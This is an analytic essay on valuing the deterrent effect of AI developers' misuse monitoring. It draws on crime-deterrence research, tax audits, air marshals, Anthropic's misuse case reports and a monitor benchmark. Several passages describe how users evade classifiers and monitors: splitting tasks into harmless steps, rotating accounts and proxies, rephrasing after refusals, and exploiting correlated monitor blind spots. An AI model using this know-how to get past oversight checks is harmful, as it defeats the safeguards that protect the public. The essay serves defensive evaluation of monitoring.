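# Measuring and valuing the deterrent effect of monitoring AI systems for misuse

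## How monitoring can prevent misuse

In misuse monitoring, an AI developer uses software and staff to examine how people use its system, so that it can find users who intend harm and act against them. Developers can do this because most customers reach the strongest language models over the internet, and every request and answer passes through servers that the developer or its partners control. Developers lose this visibility with an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters and run it on their own machines. Clifford notes in *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview from the GPT-4 period, that nobody can reliably oversee how people modify or use a model after such a release.

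Monitoring lets a developer find and close accounts used for fraud or hacking. It also deters some people who would otherwise have tried, because they expect to get caught. They leave nothing in the developer's logs, so nobody can count them directly, and a developer that judges its monitoring only by the offenders it finds leaves out this benefit. Police forces, tax authorities and airport security services have faced the same problem for much longer than AI companies, and most of the usable evidence comes from them.

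The unit to count is the attempt, meaning a deliberate effort to get an AI system's help for a harmful purpose, whether or not it succeeds. A fraudster whose request is refused has still made an attempt. If a virologist's vaccine question triggers a filter, that is not an attempt but a false positive, meaning that the developer wrongly flagged a legitimate user or request.

### What a developer can see and do

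The fastest monitoring happens during the conversation. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sets out the methods. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, check what the user sends and what the model returns. Some look for keywords. Others are language models that assess the meaning of a passage, and developers can train them to estimate the probability that it contains harmful material. All the Forum's members mention this kind of automated monitoring in their published safety frameworks. Its well-known weaknesses are that a user can split a harmful task into harmless-looking steps or spread it over several accounts, and that the filters may block a good deal of legitimate science.

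Reviewing behaviour over a longer period can help identify users who repeatedly probe for sensitive information or test the filters, even if no single message stands out. This requires the developer to have kept the conversations. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives two examples. One user was buying goods for Russian government and defence customers, but each request (price quotes, tender documents, supplier searches) looked mundane. A network of fake dating apps gave Claude instructions that read like an ordinary role-play product, and no individual exchange revealed the deception.

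Anthropic also links accounts using evidence from outside their conversations, including shared infrastructure and other metadata. In one case, it traced an account with a randomly generated email address to internet proxies that a previously banned group of accounts had used. It turned out that a reseller was using the account to relay traffic from more than a dozen unrelated customers.

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The proposed research would have altered the virus's transmissibility and its ability to evade immunity. The classifier had blocked every related exchange, but the application described civilian researchers who would work at a military institute, and human investigators looked further. They found a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where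 Anthropic does not offer its models and routed its traffic through the United States to hide this. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the relays, and shared its findings with other AI companies and government authorities.

That case used most of the responses available to a developer. Milder ones include warnings and temporary limits on access, which Clifford lists, and Anthropic can require suspicious users to prove their identity to keep their access. Referral to the police is among the most severe. Anthropic states that it shares intelligence with authorities where appropriate, and that early insight into biological cases could lead to law enforcement action in the most extreme ones. It also publishes case studies. The Frontier Model Forum describes another response, which it classes as experimental, in which the system covertly slows down or degrades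 its answers.

The September 2026 report describes current practice well but is a poor guide to how much misuse there is. It covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: hacking and other cyber operations, political influence campaigns, fraud, surveillance, work on conventional weapons, misuse of biology, and distillation (here, the unauthorised use of Claude's answers to train a competing model). Anthropic writes that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. The report therefore leaves out attempts that nobody detected, as well as routine attempts that were detected but not chosen. People who decided against trying would be missing even from a complete count of attempts.

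### Four routes to less harm

Monitoring can reduce harm by blocking a request, removing a user, deterring people from attempting misuse, or supplying information that improves defences. A single investigation may do all of these, which is a reason to estimate each effect separately.

Blocking acts on the request, so it works equally well on users who don't know they are being monitored. But a persistent user can get around it. In one of Anthropic's surveillance cases, Claude refused to produce a weekly report for a Chinese programme of "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest. The user rephrased the request and obtained guidance that named ten private citizens as targets.

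Removing a user prevents whatever that user would have done next. Nagin's *Deterrence*, a chapter in a volume on criminal justice reform, uses "incapacitation" for the crimes that prison averts by physically isolating offenders. The parallel is loose because a ban closes an account but leaves the person free. The operator of the chikungunya platform regained access within days. A ban can also come too late. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a mass surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, but the finished product ran locally on other models, so the ban stopped only further design work.

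The benefits of the information route extend furthest beyond the original offender, and they arise even if that person would never have succeeded. Anthropic reports that it used findings from a separate analysis of 832 accounts, which it had banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026, to update its classifiers and widen its detection of risky behaviour. Other companies can also benefit. In the dating-app case, Anthropic told Apple and Google how the apps evaded store review. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) treats information sharing as a separate category from detecting misuse and controlling access.

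Deterrence acts earlier than the other ways monitoring prevents misuse, because it affects whether a person tries it in the first place. It requires no contact between the developer and that person, so a case file cannot document it.

### Deterrence as a difference

Deterrence is measured by comparing what happened with what would have happened without monitoring. Let N be the number of would-be attempts, meaning the misuse attempts people would make in a given period without monitoring. The deterred share, d, is the fraction of N that people do not make on the monitored system because they expect to be caught or punished. The number of deterred attempts is then d × N.

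The words "because they expect to be caught or punished" matter because a simple before-and-after count would combine deterrence with the effect of bans that keep offenders out. Suppose, for illustration, that N is 1,000 and that the developer's system receives 700 attempts with monitoring in place. If earlier bans on active offenders prevented 100 of the 300 missing attempts, deterrence prevented only 200, and d is 0.2 instead of 0.3. Nagin reports the same problem in two generations of studies of imprisonment and crime rates, which confounded deterrence with incapacitation, and he considers them of little use for measuring deterrence.

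They had a second flaw that is likely to recur with AI. Crime rates and punishments influence each other, so a correlation between them does not show which caused which. For example, a developer that strengthens its monitoring after a surge in attacks will see heavy monitoring and heavy misuse together, and could wrongly conclude that monitoring deters nobody.

N includes only harmful attempts. If people give up legitimate uses because they feel watched, this chilling effect is a drawback of monitoring and does not count towards d.

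### The decision to try

The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of research by an agency of the US Justice Department, describes deterrence as a theory of choice in which people balance the benefits and costs of crime. Applied to an AI system, a person tries only if the expected gain, less the perceived chance of being caught times the cost of being caught, exceeds the best alternative. In symbols:

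G − pC > A

A person will attempt misuse if G − pC is greater than A. G is the gain they expect from the attempt, p is their own estimate of the chance of being caught, C is their loss if caught, and A is the value of their best alternative, which may be another tool, a different crime, honest work or doing nothing. They will therefore try if p is below (G − A)/C and stay away if it is above. With a gain of 10, a loss of 40 and an alternative worth 4, this threshold is 0.15. Someone who puts the risk at 10% expects a net gain of 10 − 4 = 6 and goes ahead, while someone who puts it at 20% expects only 10 − 8 = 2 and takes the alternative.

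The p in this condition is a belief, whereas the detection probability, q, is the actual chance that monitoring finds an attempt. A system that catches nine attempts in ten deters nobody if nobody knows about it. A developer with poor classifiers may still deter many people if it has a reputation for catching misuse, while that reputation lasts. Policing research supports the emphasis on belief. According to the National Institute of Justice, police deter crime by strengthening offenders' perception that they are certain to be caught, and seeing an officer is more likely to change behaviour than a new law with heavier penalties.

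Some good monitoring therefore has no deterrent effect. The clearest example is covertly slowing a suspicious user's answers, which works only while the user is unaware of it and so gives them no reason to revise their estimate of the chance of being caught (p). Bans are visible at least to the people banned. Published case studies can reach people who have not yet attempted misuse, although they may also teach a careful reader what gave the offenders away.

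Refusals affect a different term in the condition. Someone who expects the model to refuse expects to gain less, so G falls, but p may not change. In one of Anthropic's distillation cases, Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to extract the cyber capabilities of Claude Fable and gave up after the safeguards degraded its attempts. Anthropic observed Zhipu's employees then turn to an older Claude model and a rival company's model, expressly because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. The safeguards changed Zhipu's behaviour, but this was not deterrence as defined above, because they reduced its prospect of success and nothing in the account suggests a fear of being caught.

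At least some potential misusers think about detection. Anthropic writes that sophisticated actors know AI companies are looking for dangerous biological use and keep their work plausibly deniable as a result, so p is above zero for some people. But everyone Anthropic observed had gone ahead anyway, so these cases cannot show how many others held back.

### Certainty and severity of punishment

Evidence on crime suggests that raising the chance of being caught deters more than raising the penalty. The decision condition doesn't capture this difference because it multiplies the chance of being caught, p, by the penalty, C, so doubling either has the same effect. In *Deterrence*, Nagin (2013) found that studies of police presence consistently show deterrent effects, while lengthening already long prison sentences has at most a modest deterrent effect. Drawing on a second review he published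 that year, the National Institute of Justice concludes that the chance of being caught is a "vastly more powerful deterrent" than the punishment.

The studies that Nagin finds most convincing report effects of different sizes. California's "three strikes" law threatens people who have two serious convictions with a very long sentence for a third. Arrest rates were about 20% lower among people with two such convictions than among a comparable group who had narrowly avoided the second, though the cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. In Florida, offending barely changed at the age of 18, when adult penalties begin to apply. In a national survey, young men put their chance of going to jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points higher once they were legally adults, but there was no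 convincing evidence that they offended less. A rise in perceived risk deters someone only if it is large enough to change their decision to offend.

Nagin's later chapter narrows the principle further, to the certainty of apprehension. Punishment depends on the chances of capture, of conviction if captured, and of prison if convicted, and equal changes in these chances need not deter equally. This may be partly because arrest brings shame, damaged relationships and lost work whatever the court decides.

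It is uncertain how much of this carries over to AI, and the weak point is C. When an anonymous user is detected, the immediate consequence may be the loss of an account that takes minutes to replace, and the user's family does not hear about it. A user with a stolen access key risks even less, because the activity appears under the name of the key's legitimate owner. Nagin states explicitly that the certainty of being caught deters only if it leads to something distasteful. He bases this on a randomised trial on unpaid court fines, in which the imminent threat of even a short spell in jail was a powerful incentive to pay. The National Institute of Justice's summary omits this qualification when it contrasts the certainty of being caught with the fear of punishment.

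The finding that severity matters little comes mostly from increases to prison sentences that were already long. An account ban is a mild penalty, and Nagin thinks that making mild penalties more severe does have a material effect. His reviews therefore don't prove that developers should improve detection and ignore consequences. If a ban has almost no effect on the people who are caught, moving from a ban to a credible prospect of identification and referral could matter more than raising the classifier's hit rate by another few points, though no study of AI users has tested this.

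### Doing less, or doing it more carefully

Real offenders have options besides the two considered so far, trying and not trying. Criminologists speak of restrictive deterrence when the threat of punishment changes how people offend without making them stop. Gibbs introduced the idea in 1975 with the emphasis on offending less often, and Jacobs later widened it to include skills for evading capture (Guan and Lo, 2021, *Restrictive Deterrence in Drug Offenses*). *Advancing restrictive deterrence* (Moeller, Copes and Hochstetler, 2016) defines it broadly as reducing the frequency, severity or duration of crimes, or shifting them to other times, places or tactics.

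People can respond to the threat of being caught without doing less harm, which makes monitoring harder to value. If a fraudster runs two campaigns instead of five, the reduction in harm is a benefit of monitoring. But a fraudster who still runs all five, using a relay and disguised wording, does as much harm as before and is harder to find.

Motives are also hard to infer from behaviour. Anthropic describes a researcher outside the United States who worked on avian influenza with Claude, using a privacy-focused email provider and American servers, and interprets this as a sign that the researcher knew they needed a covert identity. But the researcher was in a region that Anthropic does not serve and would have had to hide their location to open an account for any purpose, so the precautions may have had nothing to do with fear of misuse monitoring.

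### Who counts as deterred

Five imaginary people show where the definition draws its lines.

The first person asks a model to write ransomware, gets a refusal and gives up. The system blocked this attempt, so it does not count as deterred. But if the refusal persuades the person that someone is watching, and fear of being caught prevents another attempt the next week, that later attempt counts towards d. It does not count if the person holds back only because they concluded that the model would not help.

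Monitoring cannot deter someone who has never heard of it. That person's perceived chance of being caught, p, is zero, so the quality of the developer's classifiers has no effect on their decision to attempt misuse. Monitoring may still catch the attempt if they make one. If they don't, it is because they lost interest or never had a worthwhile plan.

A would-be attacker who moves to an open-weight model for fear of detection counts as deterred, even though the attack goes ahead, because the deterred share measures attempts not made on the monitored system. This move, called displacement, reduces the value of the deterrence, possibly to nothing, because the harm done by other means has to be subtracted. A person who chooses the open-weight model because it is cheaper or refuses fewer requests was not deterred.

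Users who ask for less out of caution may make fewer attempts or ask for less dangerous help in each one. If a user would have made ten attempts but makes only three, monitoring has deterred seven. If the user still makes ten but asks only for the less dangerous parts of a plan, monitoring has deterred none, and d stays the same. The harm may still have fallen, so an estimate of the value of monitoring has to include changes in what each attempt can achieve as well as in the number of attempts.

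Finally, some people stay away because they fear the police. If they fear the police because they believe the developer monitors its users and reports them, this is clearly deterrence, even if the developer has never referred such a case to anyone. If they fear an ordinary police investigation of the eventual crime, they would have stayed away from an unmonitored system too, so their attempts were never part of N and monitoring did not prevent them.

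## Cost per detection and why it can mislead

The simplest way to judge a monitoring programme is to divide its cost by the number of misuse attempts it detects. This cost per detection does not count the people whom the monitoring deterred, but it has strengths that a developer should understand before dropping it.

### The case for counting detections

Each detection leaves a record with a date, an account and a conversation that a second reviewer can reread. An auditor can pick fifty of last month's detections at random and check how many involved misuse. A manager has to produce more cases to report more detections, but can claim to have deterred a thousand fraudsters without producing any.

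Detection figures can still be wrong, but outsiders can discover the error. *Aviation Security* (2017), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, gives an example. The Transportation Security Administration judged its airport passenger checkpoints partly by covert tests that its local staff ran. In fiscal 2015 it hired a contractor to run the tests independently at 40 airports. Screeners did worse on the contractor's tests, so the reported pass rates had probably been too high. Nobody could run a similar check on a claim about attacks that never took place.

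A developer that sets its monitoring budget by cost per detection assumes that monitoring doesn't change the number of misuse attempts, that detections rise and fall with the harm prevented, and that all detections are worth the same.

### Why deterrence raises the cost

Suppose a developer spends $20 million a year on monitoring that finds half of all attempts at misuse. In the first year hardly anyone knows about it, and users make 200 attempts. By the second year word has spread, and they make 20.

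| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts made | 200 | 20 |
| Detections | 100 | 10 |
| Cost per detection | $200,000 | $2 million |
| Undetected attempts | 100 | 10 |

The budget and the classifiers stayed the same, and undetected attempts fell from 100 in the first year to 10 in the second. Yet judged by cost per detection, the programme became ten times worse.

The formula shows why. If K is the yearly cost of monitoring, then

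cost per detection = K / (q × (1 − d) × N)

Here N is the number of would-be attempts, d is the share deterred, and q is the chance that monitoring finds an attempt. In the example, N is 200 and, if deterrence explains the whole fall, d rises from 0 to 0.9. A better classifier raises q and lowers the cost per detection. Stronger deterrence raises the cost per detection, without limit as d approaches 1. If users stopped believing in the monitoring and attempts climbed back to 200, the cost per detection would return to $200,000, and a careless manager could present this as a 90% saving.

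A team judged on cost per detection has a perverse incentive to keep its monitoring quiet, because publicity deters misuse and leaves fewer cases to detect. *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021) describes a related problem in a theoretical model of a police officer who divides time between patrolling and investigating. In the model, stronger incentives reduce crime at first, but beyond some point they increase both crime and the clearance rate, the share of reported crimes that the police solve, usually by an arrest.

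### Three reasons for finding nothing

The number of detections is q × (1 − d) × N. It is zero if nobody wants to misuse the system (N = 0), if monitoring deters everyone who does (d = 1), or if the monitor cannot detect misuse (q = 0).

If the developer finds no misuse for a whole year, there are at least three possible explanations. If nobody wanted to misuse the system (N = 0), the developer could end the monitoring and lose nothing. If 200 people wanted to but all were deterred by the fear of being caught (d = 1), ending the monitoring would lead to 200 attempts. If 200 people went ahead and the monitor detected none of them (q = 0), the $20 million bought nothing and the developer should replace the monitor.

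Staff can check whether a monitor misses misuse by planting test attempts, one of several ways to estimate detection probability. But a monitor can pass this test even if nobody would misuse the system without it. To tell full deterrence from the absence of a threat, the developer needs evidence of what people do where there is no monitoring or where they don't know about it.

### Offenders who choose the safer crimes

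The two-year example kept q at one half, which made cost per detection look like a better measure than it is. In practice, the attempts that monitoring deters may be the ones that were easiest to catch.

Cook made this argument about the police in *Clearance Rate as a Measure of Criminal Justice System Effectiveness* (1979). When the police become more effective, offenders avoid the targets that have become too risky, and the crimes that remain are those with a lower chance of arrest. The clearance rate is therefore an average over crimes that offenders chose partly because they expected to get away with them. It does not measure the risk of arrest across all possible targets, so its correlation with crime rates cannot show how much the police deter crime.

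Nagin, Solow and Lum (2015), in *Deterrence, Criminal Opportunities, and Police*, turned the argument into a model. Each criminal opportunity carries a chance of arrest, r, somewhere between 0 and 1. Safe opportunities are scarce and risky ones plentiful, which the model represents with the density (β + 1)r^β, where a higher β means fewer safe opportunities. Offenders take every opportunity whose risk is no greater than a maximum, r*. It follows that:

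- the share of opportunities that offenders take is r*^(β + 1)
- the clearance rate is r* × (β + 1)/(β + 2)

With β = 2 and r* = 0.4, offenders take 6.4% of opportunities and the clearance rate is 30%. Suppose the police find a tactic that makes every opportunity with a risk between 0.3 and 0.4 too dangerous to attempt. Offenders then take only 2.7% of opportunities, so crime falls by about 58%, and the clearance rate falls to 22.5%. For every 10,000 opportunities, crimes fall from 640 to 270 and arrests fall from 192 to about 61. If the police budget hasn't changed, the cost per arrest has more than tripled.

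A tactic that fails to deter anyone can still improve the figures. If the police raise the risk of arrest at some targets from 0.2 to 0.35, offenders who accept any risk up to 0.4 will carry on. The tactic prevents no crime, but arrests and the clearance rate both rise. Similarly, a developer could see a classifier upgrade catch more fraudsters and wrongly conclude that it deters fraud.

The model shows what can happen, but Nagin and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone could estimate its parameters from data. It also assumes that offenders weigh what they stand to gain and lose, and know roughly how risky each target is. Other criminologists have disputed parts of it. Pogarsky and Loughran (2016), in *The Policy-to-Perceptions Link in Deterrence: Time to Retire the Clearance Rate*, describe a critique by Pickett and Roche, who objected to Nagin and colleagues' scepticism about studies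 that use county clearance rates. *Optimal Policing, Crime, and Clearance Rates* (2016), from the same debate, argues more cautiously that efficient policing *may* lower clearance rates. That possibility makes a falling detection rate ambiguous for an AI developer too, at least where users have some idea which requests will attract attention.

### Studies that measured both returns

Tax authorities can sometimes measure both what enforcement recovers directly and its later effects, because a person they audit this year files another return next year.

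*A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren, Sprung-Keyser and colleagues, 2023) uses the US tax agency's internal records to compare the cost of audits for the tax years 2010 to 2014 with the money they raised. Each dollar spent on audits initially brought in $2.17 on average. The paper also examines audits assigned at random, so later differences in payments can be attributed to the audit itself. The extra tax that people paid in the years after an audit came to at least three times the initial revenue. For taxpayers in the top tenth of incomes, initial revenue and later payments together returned more than $12 per dollar spent. An agency that counted only the initial revenue would miss at least three-quarters of the total.

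Leder-Luis found an even larger gap in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (2023), a study of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. Under the False Claims Act, a private whistleblower can sue a company that overcharges the government and keep a share of what the government recovers. Leder-Luis compared Medicare spending on the care at issue in major lawsuits of this kind with spending on other care as a control. The settlements totalled about $1.9 billion, while deterrence saved an estimated $19 billion or so. However, major successful cases probably deter more than typical ones, and the fall in spending could include some treatment that patients needed.

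Neither ratio applies to AI. Taxpayers and hospitals deal with the same authority year after year under their own names, whereas a banned user can return under a new name or leave, and the developer usually can't tell which. The tax study also compared audited with unaudited taxpayers, so it measured how audits changed the behaviour of the people audited. Much of the deterrence a developer hopes for would affect people it has never contacted, which that comparison cannot capture. The studies do show that the number of attempts can respond strongly to enforcement, and that the direct return can be a small part of the total.

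### What a detection is worth

Some detections prevent no immediate harm because the model would have refused the request anyway. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) provide evidence on how monitors treat such requests. They assembled about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, including some in which a user splits a harmful job into harmless-looking steps and the agent carries them out. They also made 1,644 altered copies in which the agent complies at first and then refuses.

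The monitors' thresholds were set to flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judged its actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts with most of the models tested. A monitor that judged the whole conversation gave the refusals themselves suspicion scores of 8.0 to 9.3 out of 10 with every model but one.

Pramod and colleagues class these flags on refused requests as false positives, because the agent did nothing harmful. A developer could equally treat them as correct detections, because a refused request is still an attempt. Either way, the refusal had already stopped the harm. Suppose users make 1,000 attempts in a year, and the model refuses 700 and helps with 300. If the monitor flags 40% of the refused attempts and 90% of the others, it makes 550 detections, but 280 of them are of attempts the model had already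 refused. If the monitor costs $20 million a year, the cost is about $36,000 per detection, but about $74,000 per detected attempt that only the monitor could have stopped.

Flagging a refused request can still be useful because the user may later rephrase it successfully, and the developer may learn enough to close a whole group of accounts. Those benefits need a separate estimate. The benchmark's percentages don't describe live traffic, because a single AI model wrote the agents' side of every transcript, other AI models marked where the harm began, and no real attacker took part. A developer could find its own figure by checking its logs to see how many detections came after a refusal.

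On the split-up tasks, monitors that judged the agent's actions first raised a flag after the first harmful step and before the harm was complete in only 33% to 50% of the harmful transcripts. In most of the others, the first flag came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no harm themselves. An early flag may still stop an attack if the developer acts on it, but it gives a reviewer less evidence of what the user intends.

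Detections also differ greatly in how much harm is at stake. The same monitoring team may find a romance scam and an attempt to make a virus more transmissible. Criminologists and operations researchers noticed this problem decades ago. *Measures of Effectiveness for Crime Reduction Programs* (1975) examined five measures, including the clearance rate and the arrest rate, and concluded that an index of how serious the crimes were could lead to a better one.

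If 99 of the developer's 100 detections each prevent $10,000 of fraud and the other prevents an expected $50 million of harm from a pathogen, that one case accounts for 98% of the benefit. If the developer retuned its classifiers and found 30 more frauds but missed the pathogen case, its cost per detection would fall from $200,000 to about $155,000, but nearly all the benefit would be lost. Deterrence can also change the mix of cases detected. If publicity deters mainly petty fraudsters, the ten cases detected in the second year of the earlier example may be far more serious on average than the hundred in the first, and $2 million each could be a good price.

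### The air marshals

The US Federal Air Marshal Service shows how hard it is to settle a budget when neither side can measure deterrence. The service places armed officers on selected flights of US airlines and cost about $800 million in fiscal 2015. *Fly the Deadly Skies* (2015), a Police Magazine opinion column defending the service, complained that Representative John Duncan of Tennessee kept dismissing the marshals as useless because they had made few arrests.

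Arrest counts are a weak test of the Federal Air Marshal Service, because its officials describe deterring attacks as one of its main contributions. When GAO asked for evidence of deterrence, the officials had none. TSA, which runs the service, had data on how well four of the six security measures GAO reviewed could detect or disrupt threats, but not for the air marshals or its programme to spot suspicious behaviour. It had no data on the deterrent effect of any of the six measures, which officials said was difficult to model and quantify.

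The officials pointed instead to the fact that nobody had hijacked a US carrier since 2002, though they had no specific evidence that the marshals had contributed to this. Mueller and Stewart (2017), in *Trump's TSA Budget Fails to Cut the Obvious*, wrote that no terrorist had boarded an airliner in the United States with hostile intent since 2001, which made it hard to see how TSA could identify the "high-risk" flights on which it says it places marshals. The officials took the absence of attacks as a sign of full deterrence, while Mueller and Stewart took it as a sign of little threat. It is consistent with either explanation, and also with reinforced cockpit doors or passenger screening having deterred attackers.

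TSA staff had one piece of more direct evidence, a 2014 article in an al-Qaeda online magazine that advised attackers to avoid airports with a certain security measure. This suggests that the measure influenced attackers' choices. It doesn't show that anyone gave up on an attack, since the advice was to go to a different airport.

GAO agreed that deterrence is hard to measure but did not consider this a reason to stop trying. It cited official guidance that suggests using proxy measures closely tied to the outcome, and it proposed simulations in which testers make decisions as would-be attackers. Researchers at a centre funded by the Department of Homeland Security suggested letting covert testers choose their own method of attack, which would show which security measures they tried to avoid. One TSA official thought that beyond some point additional marshals might add little deterrence,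 and that better measurement could help find that point. In its 2017 spending plan, TSA had requested money to study deterrence, but the request was on hold because funds were short.

According to GAO's later update, TSA studied "threat shifting", meaning how adversaries respond to the security measures they perceive, from 2018 to 2021. The work covered checkpoint screening, tests of checked baggage for traces of explosives, and the air marshals. TSA examined how it could push attackers in a favourable direction by changing how visible, frequent, credible, avoidable or predictable a measure is. In 2021 the Department of Homeland Security also studied whether the deterrent effect of passenger-screening dogs could be measured. TSA officials said they had used the findings, for example when considering whether to require screening of aviation workers.

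GAO then closed its recommendation as implemented because TSA had pursued ways of assessing deterrence, as GAO had asked. The closure didn't establish that the marshals were effective, and neither GAO's update nor *Federal Air Marshal Service*, the testimony GAO's Sherman (2024) gave to Congress, reports an estimate of how much they deter. The service received $735 million for fiscal 2023 and requested $843 million for fiscal 2025.

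Mueller and Stewart argue that no plausible benefit could justify such sums. They put the full cost at more than $1 billion a year, including the seats that airlines must give up, and the benefit at less than 10 cents per dollar. They say that marshals travel on hardly more than 5% of flights and that the service would fail the cost-benefit test even at 20%. They estimate the overall reduction in risk and give no separate figure for deterrence. If they had left deterrence out entirely, it would have to be worth over $900 million a year for the benefits to match the costs.

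They also assess an alternative in which TSA cuts the marshals' budget by 75%, doubles a cheap programme that trains and arms pilots, and fits a second barrier to cockpits. They conclude that this would improve security and save taxpayers and airlines hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Deterrence is a weaker argument against this proposal, because armed pilots and extra barriers may deter hijackers too. The marshals' defenders would need to show that marshals deter more per dollar.

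### Claims that could justify any budget

The column in Police Magazine argued that officials should invest "every available dollar" in protecting passengers in the air. The main danger of arguments from deterrence is that they can justify any budget, whether $80 million or $8 billion. The service can cite attacks as a reason for more money, and the absence of attacks as proof that the money is working. An AI developer could use the same reasoning to defend a monitoring team of any size, and to dismiss complaints about privacy or wrongly blocked users.

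Anyone who claims that monitoring deters misuse has to name, in advance, an observation that would count against the claim. In the two-year example, the developer claims that publicity reduced attempts from 200 to 20. That requires the monitor to still find about half of all attempts, which staff should check by planting test attempts. If it finds only 5% of them, ten detections would imply 200 attempts, the same as in the first year, and the claim fails.

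A second prediction is that, if publicity caused the fall in attempts, the drop should be largest among the people it reached. An equal drop among people who could not have seen it would suggest another cause, such as a more attractive rival model.

Hijackings are so rare that a few more years without one would be little evidence for or against the marshals' deterrent effect. A simulation could provide evidence against it if testers who were free to choose their method planned the same attack whether or not they expected a marshal on board. That evidence would be modest, since testers may not think as terrorists do, but the officials who pointed to the absence of hijackings had no such test.

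The claim should also specify an amount. Evidence that monitoring deters some people doesn't justify doubling the spending on it, because the second $20 million may deter far fewer people than the first. The developer can calculate how many attempts the extra spending would have to deter to pay for itself, then check whether the evidence supports a number that large.

If a programme's supporters can't name any observation that would change their minds, deterrence should not be used to justify its budget. Critics who say there is no threat should also be able to name an observation that would change theirs. A lack of data isn't evidence that a programme deters nobody, and GAO did not conclude that about air marshals.

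### Where detection counts remain useful

Detection counts work well when the choice the developer is evaluating can't affect the number of attempts. If a developer runs two classifiers over the same month of stored conversations, both face the same attempts. The one that finds more serious misuse for the same money, with no more false positives, is the better detector. A sudden fall in detections is also a good reason to test the monitor, though the fall alone doesn't show the cause.

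Besides what investigators learn from each case, detections provide some of the data for estimating how many attempts went unseen.

Sometimes detections alone can justify the cost. If each of the 100 detections in the first year prevented $300,000 of harm that nothing else would have stopped, the benefit would be $30 million against a cost of $20 million. The programme would then be justified without counting deterrence, as long as the harm to legitimate users was less than $10 million. In the second year, the same calculation gives a benefit of only $3 million, so the case for the programme depends on whether it deterred the other 180 attempts.

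Finally, deterrence requires some successful detection. In the model by Nagin and colleagues, a target's risk of arrest is the rate at which the police catch people who attack it, so targets become more attractive to offenders when the police get worse at catching them. Similarly, a developer that let its detection decay because few people were attempting misuse would risk attracting more of it once users noticed that nobody was getting caught.

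## How monitoring changes an attacker's decision

A developer that wants to deter misuse needs to know how much detection it takes to change an attacker's mind. Three published models are relevant, covering a would-be bioterrorist who needs an AI system's advice many times, a propaganda office that wants cheap text, and a novice trying to make a dangerous pathogen. Only the propaganda model includes a choice to stay away because of monitoring, so the other two need some reworking before they can help estimate the deterred share, d.

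### Many requests, many chances to be caught

*Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, an early 2024 post by Ryan Greenblatt for the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, considers how a company could prevent catastrophic misuse even if users can get around its models' refusals. Greenblatt argues that monitoring can work even if it misses most harmful requests, because people who aren't experts would probably need at least hundreds of answers to build a biological weapon, and the company has to catch only one of their requests to ban them and alert the police.

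Suppose, as the post does for simplicity, that a weapon takes 100 requests and that the monitor has a 5% chance of catching each one. The user gets past one check with probability 0.95 and past all 100 with probability 0.95^100, which is about 0.6%. The monitor therefore catches the user before the last request with probability 99.4%. In general, if c is the chance of catching one request and k is the number of requests the user needs, the detection probability for the whole attempt is

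q = 1 − (1 − c)^k

The 5% allows for a tight budget, in which human experts read only the most suspicious 0.1% of requests, or 1,000 in every million. But the result depends heavily on k:

| Requests needed | Chance of catching the user |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 30 | 79% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

Redwood Research mentions that between 1 and 30 very good answers might be enough to be dangerous. It thinks so few answers are unlikely to help a bioterrorist much, but concedes that the argument may depend on this. Answers are also harder to count for AI agents, which may carry out a hundred steps on one instruction. A monitor that examines every step still has a hundred chances to detect misuse, but the agent may finish before a human reads the flagged step. Pausing users while their requests wait for human review, which the post lists as an optional measure, would help with this.

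The calculation gives the chance of catching a person who has already started, so it leaves out anyone whom monitoring deters from starting. For monitoring to deter someone, that person must know about the risk of being caught and have something to lose. The post proposes that users of a model with advanced biological knowledge submit a passport or similar proof of identity, and that the company permanently ban anyone caught seeking a weapon, refer them to the FBI and consider suing them. The company might also temporarily ban their close associates.

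Under the decision condition from the first section, people who believe they have a 99.4% chance of being caught will stay away if the loss from being caught is slightly larger than what the attempt offers over their best alternative. If they put the chance at 5%, the loss has to be 20 times that gain. Being caught partway through also prevents them from getting the weapon, which lowers the expected gain.

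Many people might try to get past the monitoring. If 200 do, and each has a 0.6% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. To limit this risk, Redwood Research proposes requiring the company to shut the service down or make the monitoring much more reliable if more than three FBI investigations into such cases are open at once. If the attempts come one after another and the investigations stay open, the chance that somebody gets through before the fourth detection is only about 2%, but it would be higher if many people tried at the same time.

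Deterrence would help here too. If fear of prosecution kept half of the 200 people from trying, the chance of at least one success would fall from 70% to 45%, even if the monitor did not improve.

### When the checks fail together

The figure of 99.4% assumes that each check is an independent chance to catch the user. But a method that gets past the monitor once will probably get past it again on the next request. In the extreme case, the monitor catches every request from 5% of users and none from the rest. It still catches 5% of requests on average, but the chance of catching a given user is 5% whether they make one request or a thousand.

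In intermediate cases, q can also be much lower than the formula gives. Suppose half of the users have a method that always evades the monitor, and the monitor has a 10% chance of catching each request from the other half. The average is again 5% per request. If each user makes 100 requests, the monitor catches nearly all of the users without the method and none of those with it, so q is about 50%. For a given average, any such difference between users makes q lower than the formula gives.

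Correlated failures also undermine the rule about open investigations. If a company's monitor can't detect a method, the company opens no investigations into the people who use it, so nothing prompts the company to act.

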